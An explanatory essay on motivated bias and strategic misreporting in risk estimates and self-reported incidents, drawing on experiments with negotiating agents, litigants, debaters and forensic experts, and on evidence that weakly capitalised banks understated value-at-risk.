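# Motivated bias in risk estimates and self-reported incidents

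## What is motivated bias, and how does it differ from error and from lying?

Motivated bias is a systematic error in judgement that favours the interests of the person judging. Psychologists mostly study it as motivated reasoning, while lawyers and physicians deal with it as conflict of interest. It becomes a practical problem when the people who know a danger best also benefit from a particular estimate of its size. Such situations are very common. Banks, for example, model the riskiness of their own loans, and AI developers report the failures of their own systems.

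In a hypothetical case, a company stores ammonia near a town, and its insurer asks how likely a serious leak is over the next ten years. The company's safety engineer knows the tanks better than anyone. She also knows that an answer above 5 per cent would double the premium and probably close the site where she works. She reports 4 per cent. The true figure, which nobody involved can know, is 10 per cent.

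A *stake* is anything a party gains or loses depending on the content of a risk estimate or incident report. The engineer has a stake because her job and the premium both depend on the number she writes down. She would also lose a great deal if a tank leaked, but she would suffer that loss whatever she had written, so it gives her a reason to get the number right. If her stake has lowered her judgement of the risk to 4 per cent, her error is a motivated bias, whether or not she notices the influence.

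*Optimism bias* and *pessimism bias* describe only the direction of an error. An optimist rates bad outcomes as less likely, or good ones as more likely, than the evidence supports, while a pessimist rates bad outcomes as too likely. Either bias can occur with or without a motive. A firm that sells leak detectors has a stake in a high figure, but a trainee with no stake may still guess too low. *Strategic misreporting*, by contrast, means reporting an estimate or count that one does not believe, for gain. If the engineer privately thinks the risk is 8 per cent and writes 4, she is lying, even if her private judgement is good.

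### Four parts of one gap

The engineer's report is six percentage points below the true figure. Some of that gap may be *chance error*, which comes from having little information and could just as easily have made her estimate too high. Some may be a bias she would have had even with nothing at stake. Some may be *motivated belief*, a further shift in what she honestly thinks because of what she stands to lose. The rest is *deliberate shading*, the difference between what she thinks and what she writes.

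Let *p* be the true risk, *r* the reported risk and *b* the risk she believes in. Let *b₀* be what she would have believed, on the same information, had nothing depended on her answer, and let *m₀* be the average of *b₀* over many engineers at comparable sites. Then

*r − p* = (*b₀ − m₀*) + (*m₀ − p*) + (*b − b₀*) + (*r − b*)

The brackets hold, in order, chance error, stake-free bias, motivated belief and shading. Here are four invented sites with the same true risk and the same report (all figures in percentage points):

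| Site | True risk | Chance error | Stake-free bias | Motivated belief | Shading | Engineer believes | Engineer reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | −6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 10 | 0 | −6 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 10 | 0 | −1 | −5 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| D | 10 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −4 | 8 | 4 |

The insurer receives four identical forms. Waiting to see whether the sites leak will not help it much, since a site with a 10 per cent risk has a 90 per cent chance of getting through the decade without a leak. The insurer would learn more from a large number of sites. If it covered 200 such sites and every one reported a 4 per cent risk, it would expect eight leaks and see about twenty. Chance error could not explain the difference, because it would make some estimates too high and others too low. But the insurer still could not tell from the number of leaks whether its engineers resembled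 the one at B, C or D.

The *planning fallacy*, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described in the 1970s, is the usual example of a bias that doesn't require a stake in the outcome. People underestimate how long their own tasks will take, even when they know that similar tasks have overrun. In 1994 Roger Buehler and colleagues asked 37 psychology students when they would finish their theses. The forecasts averaged 33.9 days, or 48.6 days if everything went as badly as it could. The students took 55.5 days on average, and only about 30 per cent finished in the time they had predicted. One explanation is that people forecast by imagining the steps of the task in front of them and ignore how long comparable tasks took. Kahneman and the management scholar Dan Lovallo later extended the idea to costs, risks and benefits. An engineer makes the same mistake about risk if she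 walks through her own valves and alarms, finds no obvious route to a leak, and ignores how often comparable systems have leaked.

The planning fallacy may depend partly on what people stand to gain from their predictions. In one experiment, the optimism disappeared when people made their predictions anonymously, which suggests that they had been trying to impress somebody. So the second bracket in the formula is best read as the answer to "What would this person have said with nothing to gain?" and not as a category for every bias that psychologists have named.

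The four parts are hard to separate in real data, as a long dispute about road and rail projects illustrates. Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2002), in *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, examined 258 transport projects worth $90 billion and found that the cost estimates used to decide whether to build them were systematically misleading. They concluded that error could not explain the underestimation and that lying explained it best. They were right to rule out chance error, which would have produced about as many overestimates as underestimates. But the pattern alone does not establish lying, because sincere optimism also leads to consistent underestimates.

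Kahneman and Lovallo made roughly this objection in 2003, in an exchange that Flyvbjerg (2021) recounts in *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management*. He had called the forecasts deliberate deception. They replied that he was assuming experts learn from their own and other people's mistakes, and that this assumption could be challenged on several grounds. After further private discussion, he and Kahneman agreed that both bias and deception were involved. Flyvbjerg expects sincere bias to dominate where stakes are low and nobody is pressuring the forecaster, as in most laboratory experiments. Where a minister or chief executive must have the project, he thinks strategic misrepresentation (his term for strategic misreporting) probably dominates, though sincere bias is still present. He does not present this pattern as a measured relationship. His more direct evidence of deliberate misreporting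 is testimony, such as the engineer who told a consultant that "if we gave the true expected outcome costs nothing would be built". That remark was reported second-hand, but it is hard to interpret as sincere optimism.

Flyvbjerg treats cognitive bias as innocent and hardwired, and political bias as deliberate. A forecaster whose need for a project leads him to honestly believe its cost will be low doesn't fit either category well.

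### How a stake bends a sincere belief

The standard account of motivated bias comes from the psychologist Ziva Kunda. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) distinguishes two kinds of goal that people bring to a judgement. People with an accuracy goal want the right answer, whatever it is, while people with a directional goal want a particular answer. Even with a directional goal, people believe what they want "only to the extent that reason permits", because they try to construct a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer and draw the conclusion only if they succeed.

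Motivated bias enters when people search their memory for facts and rules that support the answer they want. They then combine these into new beliefs that support it further. They do not notice that the search was one-sided, or that with a different goal they would have recalled different facts and perhaps justified the opposite answer. Kunda, following earlier work, called the result an illusion of objectivity.

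Suppose the ammonia engineer has industry records for 200 comparable sites, 20 of which had a serious leak within ten years. These sites are her *reference class*, a set of past cases similar enough to her own to yield a base rate, in this case 10 per cent. She goes through the 20 leaks and sets 12 aside for reasons such as older valves, a careless contractor or unusually cold winters. The reasons are all true, but it does not occur to her to ask how many of the 180 sites *without* a leak also had old valves or careless contractors. She is left with 8 leaks at 188 sites, a little over 4 per cent, and a worksheet she could show to anyone. She could not have lowered the estimate to zero this way, because some of the leaks happened at sites exactly like hers.

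Kunda collected experiments on each step. In one on memory, she and her colleagues led some people to think that introversion brings success and others to think that extraversion does. The first group, who now had reason to want to be introverts, recalled more introverted episodes from their own lives, and recalled them sooner. What people already knew about themselves limited the effect. Extraverts still rated themselves as more extraverted than introverts did, whatever they had heard about success.

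The choice of statistical rule can bend too. In a well-known puzzle, a witness says that the car in a hit-and-run accident was green, and the reader also learns how reliable the witness is and what share of the cars are green. People usually ignore that share when they estimate the chance that the witness is right. When Ginossar and Trope asked people to answer as the green company's lawyer, they used it, and gave much lower estimates where green cars were rare. The partisan role actually improved the statistics here, since the share of green cars does bear on the answer. What matters for motivated bias is when people reach for a rule, and these people reached for it when it helped their side. (Kunda conceded that they might simply have thought harder.)

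Motivated bias also changes the standard of proof people apply. Dana, in *How Psychological Research Can Inform Policies for Dealing with Conflicts of Interest*, uses a distinction from the psychologist Thomas Gilovich. When people welcome a claim, they ask "Can I believe this?", and some supporting evidence is enough. If the claim is unwelcome, they ask "Must I believe this?" and look for a flaw. The engineer asked "Must I believe this?" about each of the 20 leaks but never about the quiet sites.

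Kunda found this difference in standards in one of her studies, which had an unusually good control group in men. She gave people an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who drank a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who drank little, but only when it described the danger as serious. Men showed no such difference, although men who drank a lot of caffeine presumably had much the same prior views about coffee as the women who did. In a follow-up with another author, readers with something to fear from a study on caffeine listed fewer strengths in its methods, but they still rated the strong parts of the study above the weak ones.

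The control matters because people very often already believe what they want to be true, and a person can reasonably be harder on evidence that contradicts a well-founded view. In *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025) regard distinguishing the two influences (stake-free bias and motivated belief, in the terms used above) as one of the field's unsolved problems. They point to a 2024 study by Celniker and Ditto that measured people's wishes and prior beliefs separately and found that both biased their ratings of a piece of research. Even measuring them separately does not fully solve the problem, since people may hold the belief because of the wish, or the wish because of the belief.

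Kunda said that the evidence for her mechanism was mostly indirect and the case "by no means ironclad". Thirty-five years later, the basic effect looks solid, but the evidence for the mechanism looks uneven. Hutmacher and colleagues report that researchers have replicated the effect many times, with different materials and designs. Selective memory, which was central to Kunda's account, is a small effect that varies a good deal between studies. Selective search for new information, which she largely left out, is widespread but also variable, partly because people sometimes read the other side to refute it. Harsher judgement of unwelcome evidence is the clearest of the three processes. The basic effect also seems strongest when information is ambiguous, as it nearly always is in estimates of rare disasters.

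### What a penalty can reach

The engineer at site D believes the figure is 8 per cent but wrote 4, so an email, an earlier draft or a colleague's memory may hold the higher figure. A fine for false statements gives her a reason to write what she thinks. The engineer at site C believes her figure of 4 per cent. She can swear to it, and there is no hidden higher estimate for a whistleblower to reveal. Experiments that pay people for accurate private estimates suggest that such sincerity is common.

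Dana concludes that punishment is more likely to work on doctors who take money from drug companies if they know that the money sways them. He adds that bias is hard to prove in an individual case. Researchers detect it by comparing groups, such as doctors who attended a sponsored seminar and doctors who did not, but a court has to judge one doctor, whose preference for a drug may be genuine and even correct.

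A regulator could avoid the question of sincerity by fining the company for the leak itself, whatever anybody believed beforehand. But people respond to such a fine according to how likely they think it is. With a fine of $10 million, the engineer at C estimates an expected cost of $400,000, the liar at D estimates $800,000, and the true figure is $1 million. The fine therefore deters the engineer least, because she has persuaded herself that the risk is lower than it is.

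A stronger wish to be right may not remove motivated bias. Kunda suspected that when people want both accuracy and a particular answer, they may put the extra effort into justifying the answer they want. Nobody had seriously tested this when she wrote. In later studies, rewarding accuracy reduced the bias, but only partly.

### True reports and missing ones

A stake in the outcome can bias what people choose to report, as well as the numbers they estimate. The public may then get a false picture from statements that are all true.

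Suppose the ammonia site had ten small leaks last year and the company published an account of four, giving the correct date, cause and volume for each. This is a *self-report*, an account of an incident or risk by the party responsible for it. It has perfect *accuracy*, because everything it reports is true, but its *completeness*, the share of what should be reported that it includes, is only 40 per cent. A log that listed all ten leaks but halved every volume would be complete but inaccurate.

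Omissions from incident records have the same four sources as errors in an estimate. A form may get lost. The night shift may write down less than the day shift for reasons unrelated to anyone's interests. A supervisor may look at a puddle, ask himself whether he must call it a leak, and sincerely decide that he need not. Or a manager may delete the entry. Organisations' records often have such gaps, which carry over into later estimates. Even a careful analyst with no stake in the result, working from the four published leaks, will put the leak rate at less than half its true value.

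Checking for completeness therefore requires a different method from checking for accuracy. An inspector who compares the four accounts with the tanks and maintenance sheets will confirm all four but learn nothing about the other six. To find those, she needs a source independent of the company, such as complaints from neighbours or hospital admissions for ammonia burns. This is harder under *voluntary reporting*, where no law requires the report or the reporting party sets its scope. If the company counts only spills above 50 kilograms as leaks, and only four of the ten were that large, its list is complete by its own definition.

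## Do people with a stake believe their own biased estimates?

One way to distinguish motivated belief from deliberate shading is to ask people for the same estimate twice. They give the first answer to somebody who wants it to be high or low, and the second only to an experimenter who pays for accuracy. People who shaded the first answer now have a reason to stop, while people who believed it will give much the same answer again.

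### Buyers, sellers and their agents

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested this with the sale of a company. They put 112 people into groups of four, each with a buyer, a seller and an agent for each side. Everyone read the same report on the company. The buyer and seller each stated what they thought it was worth, and their agents endorsed that figure or suggested another. The agents also stated the most a buyer should consider paying and the least a seller should consider accepting. Both sides saw these public reports before the buyer and seller negotiated a price.

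Each agent also wrote a private valuation that only the experimenters would see, and was told to make it as impartial as possible. Eight professors of accounting and finance had valued the company at $14 million. Agents whose private valuation came within $3 million of that figure earned an extra $3, a third of the flat fee that some agents received for the whole session.

The agents' average answers, in millions of dollars, were:

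| Question | Buyer's agents | Seller's agents | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most the buyer should pay (public) | 12.6 | 20.0 | 7.4 |
| Least the seller should accept (public) | 9.4 | 16.2 | 6.8 |
| What the company is worth (private, paid for accuracy) | 9.8 | 17.6 | 7.8 |

The three questions differ, so the comparison is rough. But the gap did not shrink in private, as it should have if the agents had only been posturing in public. On average, the buyers' agents valued the company $4.2 million below the professors, and the sellers' agents valued it $3.6 million above them (the paper's text gives $2.9 million, which doesn't match its averages). The private figures could not affect the negotiation, so an agent who knew the company was worth about $14 million had no financial reason to write anything else.

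The agents had some idea that their role had influenced them, rating their bias at 4.6 on average on a scale from 0 (none) to 10 (powerful). They were much less accurate when they estimated the bias in dollars. The sellers' agents thought their role had raised their valuations by $0.89 million, and the buyers' agents thought theirs had lowered them by only $0.13 million. They misjudged the bias too badly to have corrected for it properly. They also judged their own accuracy poorly. In a second version of the experiment, 57 per cent of agents bet that their private figure was within $1.5 million of the professors', and 25 per cent were correct.

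Moore and his co-authors expected money to make the bias worse, so they paid some agents a flat $9, gave others a share of their side's gains, and made others depend on their principal to award them "future business" after the negotiation. The agents' private valuations favoured the principal under all three schemes, and the size of the bias did not differ significantly between them. Moore and colleagues conclude that answering to a partisan influenced private beliefs more than financial reward did. However, the comparison between pay schemes is weak because it divides 56 agents into six groups of about nine, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect of money. The flat-fee result is more informative. Those agents were biased even though they gained nothing from a high or low price, which suggests that paying a safety engineer a fixed salary may not make her neutral.

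The second version paid everyone a flat fee and varied how well the agents knew their principals. Some never met them, some sat beside them but exchanged only paperwork, and others spent a few minutes chatting with them about hobbies and home towns. The gap in private estimates appeared again, at $11.3 million against $16.5 million, and friendliness did not widen it. Agents who never met their principals favoured them less than the other agents did ($1.4 million against $3.5 million), but that difference could be due to chance.

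These were mostly young people recruited through newspapers and campus flyers. The same paper also includes an experiment with 139 auditors from one of the four largest American accounting firms, who judged five difficult accounting cases. Half read that the company in question had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. The first group approved the company's accounts 29 per cent of the time and the second 21 per cent. Their own valuations leaned the same way, but not by a statistically significant amount. This was a mild test, since the "client" was a line of text and the consent form bore the title "Auditor independence and bias". But nobody paid the auditors for accuracy, so their answers can't distinguish belief from shading. (A later experiment with forensic experts, described in the next section, gives better evidence on professionals.)

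In the agent experiments, the agents gave their private valuations after their public ones, and may have repeated themselves to avoid looking inconsistent to the experimenters. Moore and his co-authors acknowledge this, but reply that people often bring their beliefs into line with what they have said publicly, and that professionals would probably feel the pressure more. That may be right, but a cleaner test would ask for the private estimate before anyone had taken a public position.

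### Litigants with the same case file

In an earlier series of experiments, reported in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues gave pairs of people 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas lawsuit in which a motorcyclist was suing a car driver for $100,000. One person played the motorcyclist and the other the driver, and each knew that the other had the same pages. A judge who had also read them had awarded $30,560, but the participants did not know the figure.

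Before negotiating, each participant predicted the judge's award and could earn a $1 bonus by coming within $5,000 of it. The pair then had half an hour to settle, and both lost money in legal fees for every five minutes without a deal. If they never agreed, the judge's award applied and both paid further fees. A participant with a biased prediction could therefore lose the bonus and also fail to settle, because a reasonable offer could look insulting.

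Participants still made biased predictions. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) reports that in earlier experiments with this case, plaintiffs predicted awards almost twice as large as defendants did. The 1997 study tested a way of reducing the bias. In its untreated group, plaintiffs' predictions exceeded defendants' by an average of $21,783, and 35 per cent of pairs failed to settle. Participants wrote down their predictions before making any offers or arguing their case, so a wish to be consistent with earlier public statements cannot explain the gap.

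The 1995 experiment varied when participants learned their role, to address the possibility that stubborn people make extreme predictions and also refuse to settle, without the one causing the other. Autor (2006) describes the two conditions in the lecture notes *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*. In one, participants learned their side first, then read the file, predicted the award and negotiated. In the other, they read the file and predicted the award before learning their side, then negotiated immediately.

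People who learned their side only after reading the case settled much more often, and their predictions resembled a neutral party's. The predictions are unsurprising, as Dana points out, because these people were still neutral when they made them. The settlement rate is more informative, because both groups had the same money at stake and the same opponent once bargaining began. If people could bias their view of a case as easily after reading it as while reading it, those who learned their side late would have caught up within minutes and deadlocked just as often. Autor adds that the timing of the roles no longer seemed to matter once the analysis accounted for differences in people's predictions. The stake apparently biased people mostly while they were reading, which fits Kunda's account of a one-sided search for evidence.

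Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory and got largely the same results. The bias also appears when people have nobody to persuade. Engel and Glockner (2014), in *Role Induced Bias in Court*, describe a study in which Simon and colleagues assigned people a role in a legal case but told them the judge had already decided. The participants expected only to help write up the judge's opinion, but their own verdicts still leaned towards the side they had been assigned.

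### Advisers and debaters

A litigant reads the file looking for arguments for her side, which might give her a biased view of the case even if she did not care about the outcome. An adviser on commission has no side to argue for, so testing advisers better isolates the effect of a financial incentive.

In *Bribing the Self*, Gneezy, Saccardo and colleagues (2020) had advisers recommend one of two investments to a client. The adviser's commission depended on which one she recommended. Some advisers learned about the commission before they privately evaluated the investments, and others only afterwards. Those who learned about it beforehand were more likely to give biased advice.

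All the advisers knew about the commission by the time they made their recommendation, so learning about it early would not have helped an adviser who was willing to lie. She could decide that the other investment was better and still recommend the one that paid her. Early knowledge could help advisers who needed to think well of themselves, because it let them find reasons to prefer the investment that paid the commission. If they had already decided against that investment when they learned of the commission, they would have had to change their minds or knowingly mislead the client. The extra bias among the advisers who knew early is therefore good evidence of motivated belief. Any bias among the others could come from knowingly slanting the recommendation or from a hurried change of mind.

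This result seems to conflict with the company sale, where the agents were indifferent to their pay scheme. But those agents already had a principal to serve, and money may add little once a person has taken a side. The groups in that study were also very small.

*Self-Persuasion* (2022), by Peter Schwardmann, Egon Tripodi and Joël van der Weele, examined this question outside the laboratory, at international debating competitions where organisers randomly assign teams to argue for or against a motion. Experienced debaters know the assignment is random and have often argued the opposite side of similar questions, so they should be better able than most people to keep an assigned position separate from their beliefs. The researchers asked them about facts relevant to the motion and paid them for accurate answers. The debaters' factual beliefs shifted towards their assigned side, as did their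 confidence in its position. The shifts were smaller than in laboratory studies, but they persisted after an hour of hearing arguments from both sides. They also persisted when the payment for accuracy was ten times larger, which makes it less likely that the results above arose only because the bonuses were as small as $1 and $3.

### Are people optimistic without a stake in the estimate?

Other researchers claim that most people are too optimistic about their own lives in general. If so, an underestimate from somebody with a stake is weaker evidence that the stake caused it.

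In 1980 the psychologist Neil Weinstein asked students to compare their chances of various life events with those of their classmates. On average, they thought they were more likely than their classmates to experience good events and less likely to experience bad ones. Dana cites a similar survey from 1981 in which 90 per cent of people thought they drove better than the average driver. It seems many of these people must be wrong, because a whole group cannot be safer than its own average.

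Adam Harris and Ulrike Hahn objected in 2011 that perfectly accurate people can give answers like these. Imagine a class of 100 students and a disease with an average risk of 5 per cent. Ten students have a family history of the disease and a risk of 32 per cent, while the other 90 have a risk of 2 per cent. Everybody knows their own risk and the average. The experimenter asks them to compare themselves with the average student, on a scale from −3 (much less likely to get the disease) through 0 to +3 (much more likely). The 90 students are 3 percentage points below the average and tick −1. The other ten are 27 points above it and tick +3, the highest answer available. The class average is then

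(90 × −1 + 10 × 3) / 100 = −0.6

The class looks optimistic, although no student has made a mistake. In percentage points the differences cancel, because 90 students are each 3 points below the average risk and 10 are each 27 points above it. On the questionnaire, the ten students at high risk would have to tick +9 to balance the others. The problem is worst for rare misfortunes, where most people really are below the average risk, and many of the events in such surveys are rare. For common events the same arithmetic can make accurate people look pessimistic.

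A second body of evidence does not use the comparison scale. In 2011 Tali Sharot and colleagues asked people to estimate their own risk of a series of misfortunes, showed them the average rate for people like them, and then asked again. People changed their estimates more when the average was lower than their first estimate than when it was higher. Sharot took this to mean that people learn more from good news than from bad, which would explain why they stay optimistic despite experience.

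Punit Shah, Harris, Hahn and colleagues disputed this in 2016. One of their objections was to how the standard analysis defines good news. Suppose a woman with a family history of a disease thinks that the average risk is 10 per cent and her own is 30. She then learns that the average is 20. The standard analysis counts this as good news because 20 is less than 30, but it is bad news for her because the disease is twice as common as she thought, and she could reasonably raise her estimate. They simulated people with no optimism and found that the standard analysis could still classify them as optimists. They also ran five experiments and found no evidence of optimistic learning.

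Neil Garrett and Sharot answered in 2017 that the critics' experiments had confounds and that the simulations used untypical settings. They also reported that the bias remained when they applied the critics' methods to their own data. In 2022 Jason Burton, Harris, Shah and Hahn repeated the task with neutral events, which people have little reason to hope for or fear, and found the same lopsided learning. This looks like the more damaging result, because a preference for good news can't explain it. The standard learning task is therefore a poor way to measure general optimism, though people may still be optimistic.

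### What random assignment adds

Field evidence on people with real stakes has a related weakness. Practising lawyers' predictions about their own cases favour their own side, but Spamann (2024) notes that lawyers also choose which side to work for. A lawyer who already thinks that injured people deserve large awards may become a plaintiffs' lawyer for that reason, in which case the belief behind her high predictions came before her stake. Similarly, an engineer at a chemical company may have thought its plants were safe before she joined.

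Assigning the roles at random rules out this explanation. The people who become plaintiffs have, on average, the same temperament and prior opinions as those who become defendants, and both groups read the same file. Any distortion in the questions affects both sides alike. If the class of 100 students above were split at random into two halves, each half would average about −0.6, so the difference between them would be close to zero.

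In the previous section's formula, *b₀* (what a person would have believed with nothing at stake) has the same average on both sides, so subtracting one side from the other removes it. If people also report what they believe, as they have reason to do when their estimates are private and they are paid for accuracy, the remaining gap is motivated belief. Surveys of optimism have no second side to subtract. They compare people's answers with an average or an outcome, and the difference may include chance error, bias unrelated to any stake and faults in the questionnaire, as well as any effect of what people want.

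Researchers can't tell how much each side contributed to the gap between them without a benchmark such as the professors' $14 million, which is itself an opinion. The experiments also give little indication of how large the bias would be at a bank or a chemical plant. Participants valued companies and predicted court awards rather than estimating the chance of a rare disaster, and none of Moore and colleagues' participants risked punishment for fraud, as working auditors do. On the other hand, participants spent only a few minutes in roles they knew were arbitrary, so a real career might bias people more.

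## How far does a stake move professional risk estimates?

The agents and litigants in the experiments above were mostly volunteers who played a role for about an hour. Forensic psychologists and psychiatrists estimate risk for a living, and their estimates can help decide whether a person goes free. Several American states can confine a sex offender after his prison sentence ends if a court finds him likely to offend again, and each side usually brings its own expert. In real cases, the prosecution's experts have tended to give higher risk scores than the defense's. But lawyers choose their experts, so the gap could arise even if no expert changed a score to help the side that hired them.

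### The same offenders, scored for opposite sides

Daniel Murrie, Marcus Boccaccini and two colleagues ruled out that explanation with a deception, described in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013). They offered forensic experts two days of free training on two risk instruments. In return, the experts had to come back a few weeks later and score case files for $100 each, believing the work was for an out-of-state justice agency. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, 118 people from 15 states signed up and 108 returned.

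Each expert met for 15 minutes with a retired lawyer who was secretly helping the researchers. He told a randomly chosen half that he worked for the prosecution, and that the offenders it brought to trial were more likely than most to reoffend. He told the rest that he worked for the defence, and that not every sex offender poses a high risk. He hinted to both groups that more work might follow. Without knowing it, both groups were scoring the same files from old cases. Only four experts guessed that they were being deceived, and the researchers discarded their scores.

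One of the instruments, the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), gives an offender up to 40 points for psychopathic traits. The expert has to judge, for example, whether he is glib or superficially charming. The other, the Static-99R, has a maximum of 12 points and mostly adds up recorded facts such as the offender's age and previous convictions.

In all three main cases, the prosecution's experts gave PCL-R scores about three points higher on average than the defence's experts did. The largest effect size was *d* = 0.85, where *d* is the gap between the two averages divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. If scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.85 means that a randomly chosen prosecution expert would score the offender higher than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no bias.

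Static-99R scores differed in the same direction, but by less. *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools depends on which side they believe* (2013) reports a statistically significant difference in only one of four cases. This is probably because rating someone's charm takes more interpretation than checking a file for a previous conviction. Kunda's account of motivated reasoning predicts this pattern, since experts would find it hard to justify a biased count of convictions.

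Experts who use a structured instrument still have some discretion in how they explain the score to the court. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation* describes Caroline Chevalier and colleagues' survey of 109 evaluators. Evaluators who usually worked for the defence were more likely to favour ways of reporting a Static-99R score that conveyed the lowest possible risk. Two experts who agree on a score could therefore give a jury different impressions of the danger.

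The researchers also paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert, as if each pair had met in court. In 29 per cent of the pairs, the prosecution's expert gave a PCL-R score more than six points higher. Boccaccini told Pacific Standard that normal scoring variation would produce such a gap in fewer than 3 per cent of pairs. A gap that large could matter a good deal in court, where a score of 30 or more usually marks an offender as dangerous.

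That benchmark probably makes the effect look larger than it was, because experts on the same side also disagreed widely. In one case, the prosecution's experts gave scores from about 12 to 35. If scores follow a bell curve and the sides differ by three points on average, the 29 per cent figure implies enough scatter that about 13 per cent of pairs would have shown the same gap without any bias. On this rough calculation, working for opposite sides about doubled the number of large disagreements in the expected direction, rather than multiplying it by ten.

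It is unclear from the experiment whether the experts believed their scores. They weren't paid for accuracy, and some may have skewed their scores in the hope of more work. When the researchers showed them the results and asked who was most vulnerable to bias, they named people unlike themselves. Public employees suspected private practitioners, and experienced evaluators suspected novices. Yet neither experience nor specialty predicted whose scores were biased. Their answers look more like sincere bias than deliberate distortion, though anyone who had skewed a score on purpose would have been unlikely to admit it.

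The experiment also did not include experts working for the court, so the gap could have come from either side or both. In *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, Otzipka and Volbert (2026) asked 159 people with training in assessing witnesses, more than half of them still university students, to judge a child's allegation of abuse for the defence, for the lawyers supporting the prosecution, or for the court. The three groups' ratings of the child's credibility did not differ significantly, but those working for the defence put more weight on evidence against the child than those on the prosecution side. A stake may therefore change which evidence an expert emphasises without measurably changing the conclusion, at least in an online study that paid participants a few euros. The sample was also smaller than planned, so the study could have missed a modest effect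 on the ratings.

Murrie and colleagues expected the bias to be stronger in real cases, where experts may spend months in contact with a lawyer and can choose whom to interview. Experts also choose which side to work for, which can widen the gap between the two sides' experts in court. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, surveyed 206 forensic psychologists in places with the death penalty. Nine per cent would take capital cases only for the defence, and none would take them only for the prosecution. Those who would work only for the defence opposed the death penalty more strongly than those who would work for either side.

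### Banks that measure their own risk

Courts rarely find out whether a risk score was right, but a bank's estimate of its trading risk is tested every working day.

The estimate is called *value-at-risk*. If a bank reports a one-day value-at-risk of $10 million at the 99 per cent level, it expects its trading portfolio to lose more than $10 million on only one day in 100. Over 250 trading days, roughly a year, losses should exceed the reported figure on about 2.5 days. Regulators call each such day an exception.

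A bank has a stake in its value-at-risk estimate because regulators use it to set the capital the bank must hold against trading losses. Under the rules that applied in the 2000s, a bank had to hold at least three times its ten-day value-at-risk. Capital is expensive to raise, especially for a bank that is short of it, and a lower estimate immediately reduces the amount needed.

To discourage this, regulators count exceptions under the Basle Committee on Banking Supervision's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996). A bank with up to four exceptions in a year is in the green zone and faces no penalty. Five to nine put it in the yellow zone, where the multiplier normally rises above three and the bank has to show that its model is sound. Ten or more put it in the red zone, where the multiplier rises to four. An accurate model would produce eight or more exceptions in a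 year only about 0.4 per cent of the time.

The test is much less likely to detect small understatements. The table below lists the committee's probabilities alongside the shortfall in the reported figure that would produce each exception rate, assuming daily results follow a bell curve.

| Reported figure is too low by | Days it really covers | Expected exceptions in 250 days | Chance of staying in the green zone |
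|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 2.5 | 89% |
| 12% | 98% | 5 | 44% |
| 19% | 97% | 7.5 | 13% |
| 25% | 96% | 10 | 3% |

A bank could therefore cut its estimate by 12 per cent and still have a 44 per cent chance of avoiding any penalty that year. The committee knew that no cut-off could separate the accurate models from all the inaccurate ones, so it created a yellow zone.

Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, collected the exceptions of 16 large American, Canadian and European commercial banks from 2002 to 2013. The banks averaged 0.54 exceptions a quarter, against an expected 0.63, so on average they did not understate their risk. But that average includes long periods with almost no exceptions and the crisis years of 2007 to 2009, when the banks averaged 1.52 a quarter. UBS had 25 in its worst quarter.

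Sudden market swings could explain the burst without any bias. Begley and colleagues therefore compared each bank with its own average, which removes lasting differences in modelling skill, and with other banks in the same quarter, which removes shocks that hit every bank. When a bank's equity capital was one standard deviation lower at the start of a quarter, it had 1.17 more exceptions during that quarter. If weak banks had only taken bigger risks, they should have reported a higher value-at-risk and had no more exceptions than before. Under some simplifying assumptions, Begley and colleagues estimate that a bank with capital one standard deviation lower understated its risk by about 20 per cent, and so held about a fifth less capital against trading losses than it should have.

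The effect was largest in the quarter after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008, when accurate figures mattered most. In that quarter, the same difference in capital was associated with 4.35 more exceptions.

Another possible explanation is that the banks that lost capital in the crisis may have had the poorest models, which then failed again the next quarter. To address this, Begley and colleagues used the boundary between the green and yellow zones to compare banks whose models are probably about equally good but whose incentives differ. A bank with three exceptions in the past three quarters can expect to finish the year with about four, just inside the green zone. One more exception would bring demands for extra data and raise the multiplier from 3 to 3.4, so the bank has good reason to keep its estimates cautious. A bank that already has four expects to land in the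 yellow zone whatever it does. Beyond that point, each further exception adds only 0.10 or 0.15 to the multiplier, so the bank has less reason to avoid understating risk.

Banks on the yellow side had 2.38 exceptions in the next quarter, compared with 0.28 for banks on the green side. When the comparison included only banks closer to the boundary, the figures were 2.48 and 0.50. The increase in exceptions on the yellow side was larger for banks with low capital, though this result was of borderline statistical significance (*p* = 0.06).

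The test is clever, but only 24 observations fell in the yellow group, spread over five different exception counts, against 392 in the green group. A bank with more exceptions in the past should expect more in the future because its model is worse. The argument therefore depends on a sudden jump at the boundary between the groups, and 24 observations are too few to distinguish a jump from a steep slope with much confidence.

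Stronger evidence against the poor-model explanation comes from syndicated loans, in which several banks lend to one borrower and each estimates that borrower's risk for its regulator. Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, found that banks with less capital reported lower risk for the same credits. Because the banks were rating the same loans, the difference can't be explained by weaker banks holding safer ones. The effect held when Plosser and Santos compared each bank with itself over time, and it was stronger for large, risky and opaque loans. An opaque loan, like a PCL-R item, gives the assessor more room for interpretation.

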